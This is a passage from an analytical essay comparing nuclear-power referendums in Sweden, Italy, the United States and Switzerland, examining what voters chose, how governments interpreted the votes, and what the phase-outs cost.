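Johansson and Westerståhl find that reading absurd because Options 1 and 2 doubled the number of reactors in use. They compare calling this a phase-out to Orwell's newspeak, in which "phase out" would mean "expand". Their objection to the wording has merit, but the survey they print of what voters wanted fits their interpretation less well than they suggest.

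| What voters wanted | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the reactors within ten years or immediately | 3% | 10% | 87% |
| Use the twelve, then do not replace them | 18% | 51% | 8% |
| Use the twelve, decide about new ones later | 69% | 35% | 2% |
| Build more than twelve | 8% | 1% | 0% |

Weighted by the votes each option received, these answers put about 40% of the electorate in favor of a fast closure, 27% in favor of using the twelve reactors and then stopping, and 30% in favor of using them and either leaving the future of nuclear power open or building more. A majority therefore supported starting the new reactors (the 27% and the 30%), and about two-thirds supported eventually having no reactors (the 27% and the 40%). *Rekordstort stöd för att använda kärnkraften* (Holmberg, 2009) likewise puts support for a long-term phase-out at 66% at the time of the referendum.

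Voters therefore did reject nuclear power, but only for the distant future. Bergenäs (2009), in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls it a major flaw that nobody could vote in favour of nuclear energy. Few people would have chosen an option to build more reactors, since only 2% wanted that, according to Holmberg (2002), in *Allt jämnare på kärnkraftsfronten*. The 30% who wanted to keep nuclear power without committing to expand it had a better reason to complain, because the option closest to their view was still worded as a phase-out.

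The Christian Science Monitor also reported a strong pro-nuclear vote near the power stations, which observers put down partly to jobs. The county results do not show this as a general pattern. In Malmöhus county, home of Barsebäck, only 24.9% chose option 3, the lowest share in the country. But in the counties around the other three stations, Forsmark, Oskarshamn and Ringhals, option 3 did slightly better than it did nationally. (Counties are large, so the towns next to the stations may have voted differently.)

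The winning side planned to finish twelve reactors, run them for their full lifetimes and build no more. This was nearly the same as the Liberal bill from before the accident, and the main addition was a promise to phase the reactors out. The anti-nuclear website nonuclear.se concedes that public opposition could not stop the industry entirely but says it severely limited expansion. The cap of twelve supports this, although falling demand would probably have kept the number well below the industry's early plans anyway.

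### Where the year 2010 came from

In June 1980 parliament decided that Sweden would use all twelve reactors and close the last of them by 2010, a date that had not appeared on any ballot paper. Parliament's industry committee calculated it by taking 1985, when the last reactor was due to start, and adding a reactor's technical lifetime, which was about 25 years according to the government's bill.

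In 1988 the same committee reexamined the 25-year figure and found that it was the period over which the owners wrote off the cost of a reactor in their accounts. The stations' designers had planned for at least 40 years of use, so the same calculation would have given 2025. Johansson and Westerståhl leave open whether somebody made a mistake or distorted the figure on purpose. But Palme had already used it before the referendum. In February 1980 he told an audience in Ronneby that the reactors would run for their technically safe lifetime of about 25 years, and that the labour movement wanted to replace them with renewable energy after that. Johansson and Westerståhl concede in a footnote that the figure also appeared in option 2's campaign material. Voters who heard it had some reason to expect nuclear power to end around 2010, even if the engineering assumption was wrong.

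The government of 1980 gave up almost nothing by setting a deadline thirty years away, and the reactors could start in the meantime. Nuclear stations had produced 23 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978, a quarter of Sweden's electricity. Once all twelve reactors were running, they typically supplied about half. In 2008, after two had closed, the other ten produced 61 billion kilowatt-hours, 42% of the country's electricity. Parliament repealed the phase-out in June 2010, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*.

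### What a phase-out would have cost

Bergman's study, made for a committee the government appointed after the Three Mile Island accident, estimated the cost of closing all the reactors before 1990. Not counting money already spent, electricity from a finished reactor cost 0.05 to 0.07 kronor per kilowatt-hour, against 0.20 to 0.22 from existing oil-fired stations and 0.15 to 0.16 from new coal-fired ones. The first new coal station could not be ready before 1987. Replacing all the electricity from the six working reactors with oil-fired power would have cost about 3.5 billion kronor more a year, though using less electricity would have been cheaper than replacing all of it.

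To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Bergman used a model with 26 industries in which prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand. In the model, household consumption around 1990 would be 2 to 3% lower without nuclear power than with it. The loss from 1980 to 2000 came to between 70 and 110 billion kronor in 1979 prices, then worth roughly $17 to $26 billion. Paper and pulp mills would suffer most. Including the costs of adjustment, such as time spent out of work, would have raised the total. Using the cheapest mix of new power stations and energy saving, which the committee had not looked for, would have lowered it.

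A loss of this size would have been noticeable but bearable. Nearly 39% of voters chose option 3 after a campaign in which the other side talked constantly about jobs and welfare. It is hard to say how many people the estimates persuaded, because support for nuclear power was already recovering before the campaign, and repeated oil crises gave voters an economic reason to support it regardless of the estimates.

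Polls had a clearer effect on policy after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which spread radioactive fallout over parts of Sweden. A survey that summer found that 57% of Swedes wanted the reactors closed before 2010, and the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, warned that voters would punish politicians who ignored them. By autumn only 34% wanted closure before 2010, but in 1988 the government still scheduled one reactor at Barsebäck and one at Ringhals to close in 1995 and 1996. Dahl repeatedly called the decision "irrevocable". According to a motion in the Riksdag, these early closures contradicted the referendum, whose winning side had wanted to use the reactors.

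The Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Centre Party revoked the decision in 1991. Bergenäs attributes this to fierce criticism from industry and trade unions about the cost. By one estimate, an early phase-out would cost more than 200 billion kronor and eliminate 50,000 to 100,000 jobs. An article in the IAEA's bulletin also lists the economy as one reason, citing Swedish authorities who expected industry's electricity costs to double. These warnings mattered to the Social Democrats because the jobs at risk were in paper, steel and timber, and their union allies were among the critics.

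Cost estimates for a phase-out stayed high. *In the News* (1996), from the pro-nuclear publication Atomic Insights, reported a study that put the direct cost of closing all twelve reactors early at about 250 billion kronor. The study assumed that Sweden would have to replace all the lost capacity and that each reactor could run economically for at least 40 years. Öko-Institut (1998), a German environmental research institute working with Swedish researchers, described a scenario in which the last reactors closed in 2008 and efficiency and biomass replaced them, creating jobs.

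This dispute depended largely on how long the reactors were assumed to last. A 2010 deadline would waste very little if reactors wore out after 25 years, but up to fifteen years of cheap electricity from each of the newest ones if they could run for 40. Keeping the 1980 promise therefore became more expensive as engineers and politicians accepted that the reactors would last longer.

### The 1997 agreement and the closing of Barsebäck

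In February 1997 the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the Left Party made a new deal, which parliament approved that spring. It dropped the 2010 deadline for the phase-out without setting another. In exchange, both Barsebäck reactors would close, the first by July 1998 and the second by July 2001, provided that new electricity production and lower consumption could make up for the loss of the second.

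Few Swedes wanted the government to close reactors that the safety authority considered fit to run. Johansson and Westerståhl put the share at just under 20% of the public and just under 10% of professors in science and technology. A phase-out in general had more support, with about 40% for and 35% against in 2001, according to Holmberg. But Johansson and Westerståhl have good grounds for attributing the closures to party bargaining over issues such as coalitions and repairing the state's finances. The movement's influence in 1997 came through the Centre Party, whose support the Social Democrats wanted.

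A law that took effect in January 1998 let the government withdraw a reactor's right to operate and required the state to compensate the owner, assuming the reactor would otherwise have run for 40 years. That February, the government ordered Barsebäck 1 to close by the end of June. Its owner, the utility Sydkraft, challenged the order in court and complained of discrimination to the European Commission, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. The Supreme Administrative Court suspended the order in May 1998, upheld it in June 1999 and gave the company until the end of November to close the reactor.

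Sydkraft wanted to be compensated in electricity rather than money, and largely was. Under the settlement described in Regeringen's *Godkännande av avtal om ersättning i samband med stängning av Barsebäcksverket, m.m* (2000), the government's bill, Sydkraft and the state-owned Vattenfall combined Barsebäck with Vattenfall's four Ringhals reactors in one group, and Sydkraft received 25.8% of it. That share entitled Sydkraft to as much electricity, at the same cost, as if Barsebäck 1 had run for 40 years. The state then paid Vattenfall for the share it had given up. Cision's *Barsebäck*, the press release from the day of the closure, values Vattenfall's total compensation at about 5.7 billion kronor, less than half of it in cash from the state. The rest included a stake in Barsebäck 2 and yearly payments from Sydkraft.

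Barsebäck 1 closed on 30 November 1999, after 24 years. Barsebäck 2 was due to close in 2001 but stayed open because the replacement electricity was not ready. The government then spent two years trying to agree with the power companies on a timetable for closing all the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the talks failed in October 2004 because the companies wanted a guarantee that later governments would keep to the terms, and because they assumed the reactors would last 60 years while the government assumed 40. Barsebäck 2 closed in May 2005 under a settlement modelled on the one for Barsebäck 1.

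| What the state paid for Barsebäck | Million kronor |
|---|---|
| To Vattenfall for reactor 1 | 2,639 |
| Extra cost of running reactor 2 alone until 2017 | 2,200 |
| Extra cost of looking after reactor 1 once closed | 1,100 |
| To Vattenfall for reactor 2 | 4,100 |
| Extra cost of looking after reactor 2 once closed | 1,530 |
| Saved because reactor 2 no longer ran alone | −2,400 |

NS Energy puts the net cost of the second closure at 3.2 billion kronor. The two closures together cost the state roughly 9 billion kronor, or a little under €1 billion, though this total combines figures from different years. Some of the money went to Vattenfall, which the state owned, so the public's real loss was the electricity that the company could no longer sell.

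Barsebäck is weak evidence against the commercial-value claim, because the state paid the owner for its commercial interest rather than overriding it. Cision's *Barsebäck agreement approved by shareholders at Sydkraft's Special General Meeting* describes the settlement for reactor 1 as full compensation, and a Vattenfall manager called the terms for reactor 2 reasonable.

Lönnroth reports that by 2006, extra capacity at the Ringhals, Forsmark and Oskarshamn nuclear plants had largely replaced the electricity lost from Barsebäck. The ballot allowed this because it had limited Sweden to twelve reactors without limiting how much each could produce.

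## Italy from 1986 to 1990 and the votes after Chernobyl

Italy had four nuclear power stations, three of which were still operating in 1986. Latina (153 megawatts) had started in 1963, Trino (260) in 1964 and Caorso (860) in 1978. The fourth, Garigliano, had closed in 1982. At 65% of full output, the remaining three would have produced about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly 3% of Italy's electricity consumption in 1990. Sweden was getting a quarter of its electricity from reactors when it voted, so closing them would have removed a much larger share of its supply.

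Most of the nuclear capacity Italy stood to lose had been planned but not built. In 1973 and 1974 Enel, the state electricity company, ordered four reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, two for northern Lazio and two for Molise on the Adriatic coast, according to the environmental history journal Altronovecento (2011). The first national energy plan, in 1975, made reactors a priority, but regions and towns would not accept them. *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (Labbate, 2025) traces how parliament kept rewriting the procedure for choosing sites to get around their refusals. A 1975 law gave regions 50 days to propose at least two sites, but it had little effect. A nuclear station also cost about twice as much to build as an oil- or coal-fired one of the same power, and Enel kept building oil-fired stations in the meantime.

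In January 1983 parliament passed a law that let CIPE, the committee of ministers responsible for economic planning, choose the site for a power station if the local authorities missed their deadlines. The law also required Enel to pay the towns and regions that hosted power stations. On 20 March 1986 CIPE approved a programme of six nuclear stations of 2,000 megawatts each, which together would have more than nine times the nuclear capacity then operating. Two had sites, at Montalto di Castro on the coast north of Rome and next to the old reactor at Trino. Lombardy and Puglia would get one each, and nobody had decided where to put the other two.

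Italian planners had overestimated demand, as planners had elsewhere. According to a Senate speech in Altronovecento (1990), the 1981 energy plan forecast that Italy would need 310 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1990. Actual demand was about 240 billion, and the difference is about what all six stations would have produced.

### Chernobyl and the three questions

On 26 April 1986, five weeks after CIPE approved the programme, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an experiment by its own technical staff. The reactor had no containment structure to hold in the radioactive material, and a cloud of it drifted across Europe. Labbate objects that an unauthorised experiment on a badly protected reactor was weak evidence about Italian stations. That may be fair, but the argument had little influence on the public. The small Radical Party had called unsuccessfully for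 a nuclear referendum at the end of the 1970s, and the Environment & Society Portal credits fear of the cloud with giving the idea the political momentum it had lacked.

On 8 May, twelve days after the explosion, Edoardo Ronchi and other campaigners registered their requests for a referendum. By 6 August they had handed in about 950,000 signatures for each question, nearly twice the 500,000 that the constitution requires. Meanwhile, in June, both houses of parliament told the government to take no new steps on the energy plan until a national conference had weighed the benefits and risks of nuclear power. When the conference met in February 1987, the experts wanted to keep nuclear power, and the plan survived. Environmental groups had pulled out a few days before, and politicians largely ignored the conference.

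Since an abrogative referendum can only delete existing law, the campaigners chose three provisions that helped Enel to build. They also had to get past the Constitutional Court, which had rejected an earlier nuclear request in 1981. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), the ruling that admitted all three questions, prints the text under attack:

- **Siting.** One clause of the 1983 law let CIPE choose the site of a nuclear station when the regions and towns had not agreed on one in time.
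- **Payments.** Twelve other clauses of that law made Enel pay local authorities. Host towns and their neighbours shared 0.50 lire for every kilowatt-hour from fuels other than oil and gas, and 12,000 lire for each kilowatt of nuclear capacity under construction. A station of 2,000 megawatts would have brought them 24 billion lire, about €12 million, before it produced anything. Coal-fired stations also qualified, at lower rates, so this question went well beyond nuclear power.
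- **Foreign projects.** A few words in a 1973 law let Enel join foreign companies in building and running nuclear stations. The best-known example was Superphénix, an experimental French reactor.

The constitution forbids referendums on laws that ratify treaties, and Italy belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The court found no conflict. It treated Enel's foreign partnerships as ordinary business contracts and the other two provisions as domestic matters. The government submitted no arguments against the requests.

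### What the parties wanted, and how people voted

Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, was prime minister when CIPE approved the six stations. His party had doubts about reactors long before Chernobyl. It abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977, and some of its leading members proposed a three-year moratorium in 1979. After the accident Craxi backed all three questions, but the Socialists wanted a pause of a few years, with more research into safety. The party insisted in its campaign document that the vote was about the safety of nuclear power and not a yes or no to it.

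The Communists, then in opposition, also dropped their traditional support for reactors, though they were divided. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in the governing coalition, feared losing votes and left the matter to their supporters' consciences, according to the Environment & Society Portal. They did ask them to vote no on foreign projects, but under a third of their voters did so, the Communist daily l'Unità (1987) reported. Only the Republicans and Liberals, two small coalition parties, still clearly supported nuclear power. After an early election in June 1987, Green deputies entered parliament and Giovanni Goria, a Christian Democrat, became prime minister.

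A yes vote was a vote to delete the provision. The results of the votes on 8 and 9 November 1987 come from *Referendum popolari*, the archive of the Interior Ministry's Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali.

| Provision to delete | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPE's power to choose nuclear sites | 20,984,110 | 5,059,819 | 80.57% | 65.10% |
| Payments to towns and regions | 20,618,624 | 5,247,887 | 79.71% | 65.12% |
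| Enel's nuclear projects abroad | 18,795,852 | 7,361,666 | 71.86% | 65.09% |

These majorities were far larger than Austria's, but turnout was the lowest in the forty years of the Republic, as l'Unità noted two days after the vote. It was still well above the 50% that makes an abrogative referendum valid. La Repubblica (1987) put turnout at 62% in Rome and 61.5% in Milan. About one ballot in eight was blank or spoiled, and La Repubblica mentioned Neapolitans who had voted for the footballer Maradona. Those who voted to remove CIPE's siting power made up 46% of the electorate.

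On the same days, Italians also voted on two questions about judges and ministers, and 80% and 85% voted yes. An 80% yes vote was therefore not unique to nuclear power, and some of it may reflect party advice or a general willingness to repeal laws. But voters did distinguish between the nuclear questions, as about 2.3 million more people voted no on foreign projects than on siting.

### How three deleted provisions closed every reactor

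The vote changed very little in law. All three working stations could keep running, and Enel could finish Montalto and the new station at Trino, which already had their sites. Any further stations would need the consent of local authorities that had been refusing it for over a decade, and Enel could no longer offer them the payments provided for in the 1983 law. Enel also had to give up its nuclear holdings abroad. In Italy, the vote had probably ended only the plans for the programme's last four stations.

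People now often simplify what Italy voted on. In *Phasing out nuclear power*, De Rougemont and Debiez (2026) write that Italy voted "to phase out nuclear power, with 80.6% of the vote", but that percentage is from the question about who chooses where plants are built.

The argument over what voters had meant began at once. L'Unità wrote in its 10 November editorial that voters very clearly wanted an energy plan that went beyond nuclear power, even though the ballot could not have contained those words. On the same day two Green deputies, Gianni Mattioli and Massimo Scalia, called for an immediate halt to all nuclear activity. The Republican industry minister, Adolfo Battaglia, played down the result. He set up a technical committee to write a new energy plan, and the Greens complained that the committee included no environmentalists.

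Goria's government at first decided to plan no more stations for the time being, but to keep a "limited nuclear presence" in both research and production. CIPE suspended work on the nuclear part of Montalto in late November and early December, before the official proclamation of the result. On 23 December it closed the 24-year-old station at Latina and suspended the new one at Trino.

On 18 December the Chamber of Deputies backed the government in a vote of confidence, but sources disagree about what the resolution meant for nuclear power. Labbate, who used the parliamentary minutes, says that it supported keeping some nuclear power. Italy's energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, says in *Verifica di congruità dei criteri adottati per determinare i rimborsi degli oneri* (1998) that the resolution committed the government to closing and converting the existing stations.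 Labbate's version fits better with what happened next, because the government did not order Caorso or the old reactor at Trino closed for another two and a half years.

The compromise broke down over Montalto. The government had promised to decide by the end of January 1988 whether to finish it as a nuclear station or convert it to gas, but let the date pass to avoid a fight with Craxi's Socialists. On 10 March it decided to reopen the building site. The Socialists protested, and Goria resigned the next day.

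The next prime minister, Ciriaco De Mita, led the same five parties and kept Battaglia as industry minister, but told the technical committee to plan without nuclear power. The committee did so, but still described some use of nuclear power as "indispensable" for meeting European energy targets. In August 1988 a decree permanently ended nuclear construction at Montalto. The new energy plan also turned away from very large power stations of any kind, as l'Unità's *Stop ai megaimpianti* (1988) reported. In June 1990 the Chamber debated motions to close the Caorso and Trino plants, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Seduta del 12 giugno 1990* (1990). CIPE ordered both closures on 26 July, when Caorso was twelve years old.

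Labbate concludes that leaving nuclear power was a purely political decision and that the government had at least one alternative, since a complete exit was not on the ballot and could not have been. The sequence of events supports this, as even the Socialists, who did most to force the exit, had asked only for a moratorium. But Labbate understates the movement's influence when he attributes the outcome to politicians' desire for popularity. Campaigners had made nuclear power politically damaging to defend, and a coalition that depended on the Socialists could not overrule them on the issue. The decisive veto in Italy came from inside the government, whereas in Austria a government with its own majority lost to an alliance of protesters and the opposition.

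### Who paid, and how

Within days of the vote, Enel asked who would repay 6,550 billion lire if Italy left nuclear power, according to a newspaper headline that Labbate cites. Enel eventually received more than that. Between 1990 and 1994 the government recognised claims of 10,738 billion lire from Enel and the firms that had been building the stations. The claims included abandoned works, unused fuel, idle staff and the earlier dismantling of reactors. Payment was slow, so interest built up.

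| Compensation, as of the end of 1997 | Billion lire | Billion euros (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Enel | 8,881 | 4.6 |
| Building contractors | 1,857 | 1.0 |
| Interest for late payment | 4,586 | 2.4 |
| Total | 15,324 | 7.9 |

The total comes to about €170 for every person entitled to vote in 1987, close to Austria's €200 for a single reactor. In a consultation paper of May 1998, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas called the payments for unused fuel excessive and found mistakes in the interest calculations. The government had paid for fuel on the assumption that the new Trino station would start in 1994, although Enel expected 1997. The Autorità later corrected one error worth 76 billion lire, under 1% of the recognised claims.

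Electricity customers paid for Enel's compensation, though most of them probably didn't notice. Their bills already included a temporary surcharge from 1984, which covered the high fuel costs of earlier years and was due to end in December 1988. CIPE kept it, reasoning that energy was cheap enough at the time for the surcharge to compensate Enel with no cost to the state and almost no change in prices. Italians therefore missed a price cut, which a government can survive much more easily than a price rise.

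By 1997 the charge was 9.1 lire per kilowatt-hour, a little under half a euro cent, and the regulator cut it to 1.4 lire while it checked the claims. A 1991 law had diverted 2,870 billion lire of the money over eight years from the nuclear exit to replacing tax revenue lost under the same law.

The compensation is a poor measure of what Italy lost, because much of it repaid money spent before the decision. The country lost cheap electricity, most of which would have come from stations that had not yet been completed. Montalto and the new Trino station would together have produced about 23 billion kilowatt-hours a year, three times as much as the old reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy* describes Montalto as almost complete when the government converted it, but Enel expected in its January 1988 programme that the two units would be ready only in 1991 and 1992,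 so finishing them would have taken several more years of spending.

Enel got some use out of the site by converting it to burn gas. Labbate puts the extra cost at about five billion lire (€2.6 million), which is implausibly little for a power station of this size and probably a mistake for five thousand billion.

Italy met the rest of its energy needs with fossil fuels and imported electricity. The technical committee wanted to cut oil from 59% of the country's energy to 45% by 2000, and to raise gas from 21% to 28% and coal from 10% to 16%. It expected Italy to keep depending heavily on foreign suppliers, including for electricity from France and Switzerland, although it hoped to reduce the share of imported power. These substitutes left Italy more exposed to foreign prices than reactors would have.

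Every reactor has to be dismantled eventually, so only the part of the dismantling cost that came early, before Enel had saved enough for it, counts as a cost of the decision. The compensation to Enel already included that part. X Commissione (2007), a parliamentary hearing, put the full cost of dismantling, which is often added to the cost of the decision, at about €4.3 billion. The state company in charge had spent some €800 million of that by 2006.

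### The figure of €50 billion

Government and press sources give a far larger figure for the cost of leaving nuclear power. Claudio Scajola, minister for economic development in a government that wanted to build reactors again, said in an interview by Rossi (2010), *Il nucleare darà lavoro. La competenza deve essere solo dello Stato*, that it had cost Italy "over 50 billion euros". He did not say how the figure was calculated. AI Impacts quotes the same government giving the figure in 2008, also without a calculation. *Quando l'Italia era una potenza nucleare* (2011), published in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana two days before the 2011 vote that stopped the government's plan, put the cost at about €45 billion, with the words "it is calculated".

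The documented costs are far below €50 billion. Compensation with interest and the entire dismantling programme add up to about €12 billion, and that sum counts some costs twice. Higher electricity prices would have to account for the remaining €38 billion or more.

A rough calculation can test whether it could. If the three old stations had run until the end of 2008, Montalto had been fully in operation from 1992 and the new Trino station from 1998, all at 65% of full output, together they would have produced about 470 billion kilowatt-hours. To lose €38 billion on that amount, Italy would have had to pay about 8 cents more for each replacement kilowatt-hour than for a nuclear one. In the same interview, Rossi cited a government estimate of 4 cents for the full price of a kilowatt-hour from new Italian reactors, and a Citigroup estimate of over 7 cents. It is hard to believe that power from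 gas or coal would have cost 8 cents more than nuclear power. Including the four stations that had no building sites would lower the premium, but the cost of building them would then have to be subtracted from the total.

On the other side, a dossier by the Greens claimed that Italy had spent €12 billion in twenty years on managing radioactive waste alone, according to Blitz Quotidiano. That cannot be right if dismantling and waste together had cost only €800 million by 2006. The Greens' figure is close to the sum of the compensation and the estimate for dismantling, which may be where it came from.

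AI Impacts treats the €50 billion as a serious estimate and converts it to €1.8 billion a year. Spread over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008, it comes to about €2.4 billion a year. Dividing €2.4 billion by Italy's electricity consumption in 1990 gives one euro cent per kilowatt-hour, about twice the surcharge customers paid in 1997.

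## Referendums that kept nuclear power, from 1976 on

Austria, Sweden and Italy are the usual examples because opponents of nuclear power got at least part of what they wanted there. They lost most other votes. Anyone who studies only the successes will overestimate how often such campaigns succeed. It will also be unclear why those campaigns succeeded, since the failed ones may have followed the same accidents, had the same budgets and made the same arguments.

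### California and six other states in 1976

On 8 June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, a proposed law that citizens had put on the ballot by petition. Its supporters described it as a safety measure, and the nuclear industry called it a ban in disguise. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), it set two conditions for nuclear stations. Congress had to repeal the $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident, so that victims could count on full compensation. The state legislature also had to find, by a two-thirds majority, that tests had proved the safety systems and that the waste would stay contained.

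If Congress kept the limit for more than a year, or the legislature took more than three years to decide, working reactors would have to cut their output to 60% of capacity. After five years they would lose another ten points annually, and the last would close by June 1987. Congress had reaffirmed the limit by an overwhelming majority six months before the vote, so the industry's description was fairly accurate. (The Reporter thought this condition probably conflicted with federal law, so a court might have struck it out.)

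The initiative lost by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430, or 67.5% to 32.5%, according to the *Proposition Summary* for the ballot.

Utilities and reactor manufacturers had a campaign fund of $7 million, against about $1 million on the other side, and the California Supreme Court had struck down the state's spending limits. That advantage is one possible explanation for the result, but the industry may not have needed to change many minds. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978, about the same share as voted no. The study also surveyed over 1,000 adults. Most knew very little about nuclear stations, and how much they knew had almost no bearing on whether they liked them. Their views depended most on how likely they thought radioactive waste was to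 harm future generations.

The proposal probably also lost votes because it was so severe. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic and that its supporters had run a weak campaign. The company was not neutral, but the Environmental Law Reporter suggested something similar. Six days before the vote, the legislature had passed three milder laws. They blocked new nuclear stations until the state was satisfied that approved technology existed for reprocessing used fuel and disposing of high-level waste, but exempted stations already running or substantially built. Undecided voters may have thought the harsher measure was no longer necessary.

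California therefore kept its reactors and put conditions on new ones. Proposition 15 lost, but the legislature probably wouldn't have passed those laws that week without it on the ballot.

In November 1976, Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington voted on their own nuclear initiatives. All six failed, most by about two to one, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Unleashing Nuclear Power* (1976). Arizona's lost 70% to 30% (Ballotpedia, *1976 ballot measures*). Oregon's resembled California's. Its conditions were an end to the liability limit, tested safety systems, secure waste disposal and a two-thirds vote in both chambers for each site (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 9*). Washington's would have required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for new stations (Ballotpedia). These proposals mainly concerned the growth of nuclear power, yet they did no better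 than California's, which threatened reactors already running.

Opponents did win some American votes soon afterwards. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot* lists two from 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident: Hawaii restricted nuclear power, and Montana gave its voters a say over any proposed nuclear facility, two years after rejecting a similar role for its legislature. Neither state had a nuclear power station to close. In the late 1970s, voters in Missouri and Oregon barred utilities from charging customers for power stations still under construction. That made reactors harder to finance, but the Oregon rule applied to every kind of power station.

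In September 1980, eighteen months after Three Mile Island, Maine voters rejected a proposal to close the state's only nuclear station and ban new ones.

### Sacramento and a reactor that hardly worked

On 6 June 1989, voters in Sacramento, California, became the first anywhere to close a working nuclear plant. The 873-megawatt Rancho Seco reactor had been in commercial operation since April 1975, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Rancho Seco 1*. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned utility whose customers elect its board, owned the plant.

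Sabey's *Sacramento Turns Out Rancho Seco* draws partly on interviews with the campaigners. The reactor broke down on the day of its dedication and was out of service for thirteen of its first eighteen months. It had over 100 emergency shutdowns in fourteen years, and over its life it averaged 38% of full output, or about 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Forecasters had assumed 65%, or 5 billion, so each kilowatt-hour had to cover about 70% more of the station's fixed costs than forecast.

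A control fault in December 1985 shut the reactor down for 27 months, while the utility spent over $400 million on repairs. Electricity rates rose 184% in ten years. The utility still argued that closing the reactor would cost more than running it, and that customers should use an asset in which they had invested over $1 billion. Voters in Austria and Sweden had heard the same sunk-cost argument. The campaign group Sacramentans for Safe Energy thought safety concerns would never persuade a majority to write off so much money, so it campaigned on electricity bills.

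In June 1988, 49.6% voted to close Rancho Seco immediately, while 51.7% backed the utility's rival proposal to run the reactor for a trial of up to eighteen months and then vote again. The reactor ran well that summer, so the board brought the second vote forward to take advantage of this, but the reactor broke down again in the autumn. A committee led by the utility's chief executive concluded that the utility would be better off without the reactor, and the firms that had designed and built it refused to take over its licence and liabilities.

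In the second vote, 53.4% opposed running the Sacramento nuclear plant any longer, on a turnout of about 40%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. The result was not binding, but most of the board had promised to respect it. The industry and its allies had spent about $1 million, and the campaigners for closure had spent about $250,000.

The Sacramento vote shows that a better-funded side can lose. But it is weak evidence against the commercial-value claim, because the reactor was a bad investment by then. The campaigners' own polls found that most people in Sacramento still supported nuclear energy in general. Sabey thinks the reactor could be closed only because the voters owned the utility.

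Hutchinson, in *Locals force nuclear power plant to close*, called the Sacramento vote the first success in 16 such efforts in the United States. *Ranch Seco* (1989), an article in the journal Energy Economist, also counted 15 earlier defeats and suggested that Sacramento might be a special case. Both counts must have left out Hawaii and Montana.

### Nine Swiss votes, from 1979 to 2017

Switzerland offers the best evidence because it voted nine times on different proposals. Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a binding vote on a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of both voters and cantons (the Swiss states) to pass. They can also force a vote on a law that parliament has passed, which needs only a majority of voters.

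The first Swiss vote took place on 18 February 1979, five weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. The initiative would have required the consent of voters in the surrounding municipalities and in every canton within 30 kilometres for any new nuclear station. It lost by 51.2% to 48.8%, after publicly owned utilities had spent heavily against it. In a survey reported in Menzi's *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke* (2010), about 15% of no voters believed they had voted against nuclear stations. Nationally, that would be about 145,000 people, over three times the margin of 45,447 votes. The initiative might have failed anyway, since it also needed a majority of cantons and won only 9 of 23, and some yes voters may have been confused too.

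In May, 68.9% of voters accepted a milder law that required parliament to approve new stations and developers to prove the country needed them. According to Menzi's *Die Rechnung geht auf* (2010), the electricity industry opposed this law at first but came to see it as reasonable compared with the initiative. The most radical opponents of nuclear power had forced the vote because they wanted construction to stop altogether.

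In 1984, 55% of Swiss voters rejected an outright ban on new nuclear stations. In a survey reported in Menzi's *Kernkraftwerke bleiben am Netz* (2010), just under half of the no voters favoured nuclear power, and slightly more voted no because they saw no alternative to it. Of all respondents, 54% had a rather negative view of nuclear stations, so many Swiss disliked the technology but doubted that there was a substitute.

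### Why the Swiss chose a pause in 1990

After the Chernobyl accident, the Swiss voted on two more initiatives on 23 September 1990. They accepted a ten-year moratorium on licences for new reactors, with 54.5% in favour, and rejected a phase-out that would have closed the existing reactors as soon as possible, with 52.9% against. At least 7% of voters must therefore have supported the moratorium but not the phase-out.

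Switzerland gave up very little under the moratorium. The moratorium's original target was a station planned at Kaiseraugst, where protesters had occupied the site for nearly two months in 1975. The station's backers had abandoned it for good by 1989, as Caretti (2025) recounts in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, leaving only two other proposed stations under discussion. The reactors already running produced about 40% of Swiss electricity.

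According to Menzi's *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (2010), supporters of the moratorium feared the risks of nuclear power and hoped for a ten-year pause for thought. They wanted Switzerland to use that time to explore other sources of energy, and it could return to reactors afterwards if there really was a shortage.

Voters who rejected the phase-out feared an electricity shortage and found the proposal too radical, according to Menzi's *Trotz der Katastrophe von Tschernobyl* (2010). Supporters of the phase-out thought Switzerland could replace all its nuclear electricity by 2030, but more than a third of voters expected the plants to close immediately. The government opposed both initiatives, so its advice cannot explain why the phase-out failed and the other initiative passed.

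In May 2003 Swiss voters again faced two proposals on the same day and rejected both. A phase-out that would have closed the three oldest reactors within two years won 33.7%. Another ten-year moratorium, which would also have made it harder to run reactors for more than 40 years, won 41.6%. The business federation Economiesuisse spent 12 to 15 million francs on the campaign, according to Menzi's *Zeitbombe oder Wirtschaftsmotor?* (2010).

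Swissinfo's *Marathon vote failed to resolve nuclear dilemma* reported that most Swiss still opposed new reactors and that many had found the nine-question ballot confusing. Menzi's *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner* (2010) attributes the moratorium's defeat largely to how little voters knew about it, and reports that almost a third of those who rejected it could give no reason.

### A deadline refused and a ban accepted

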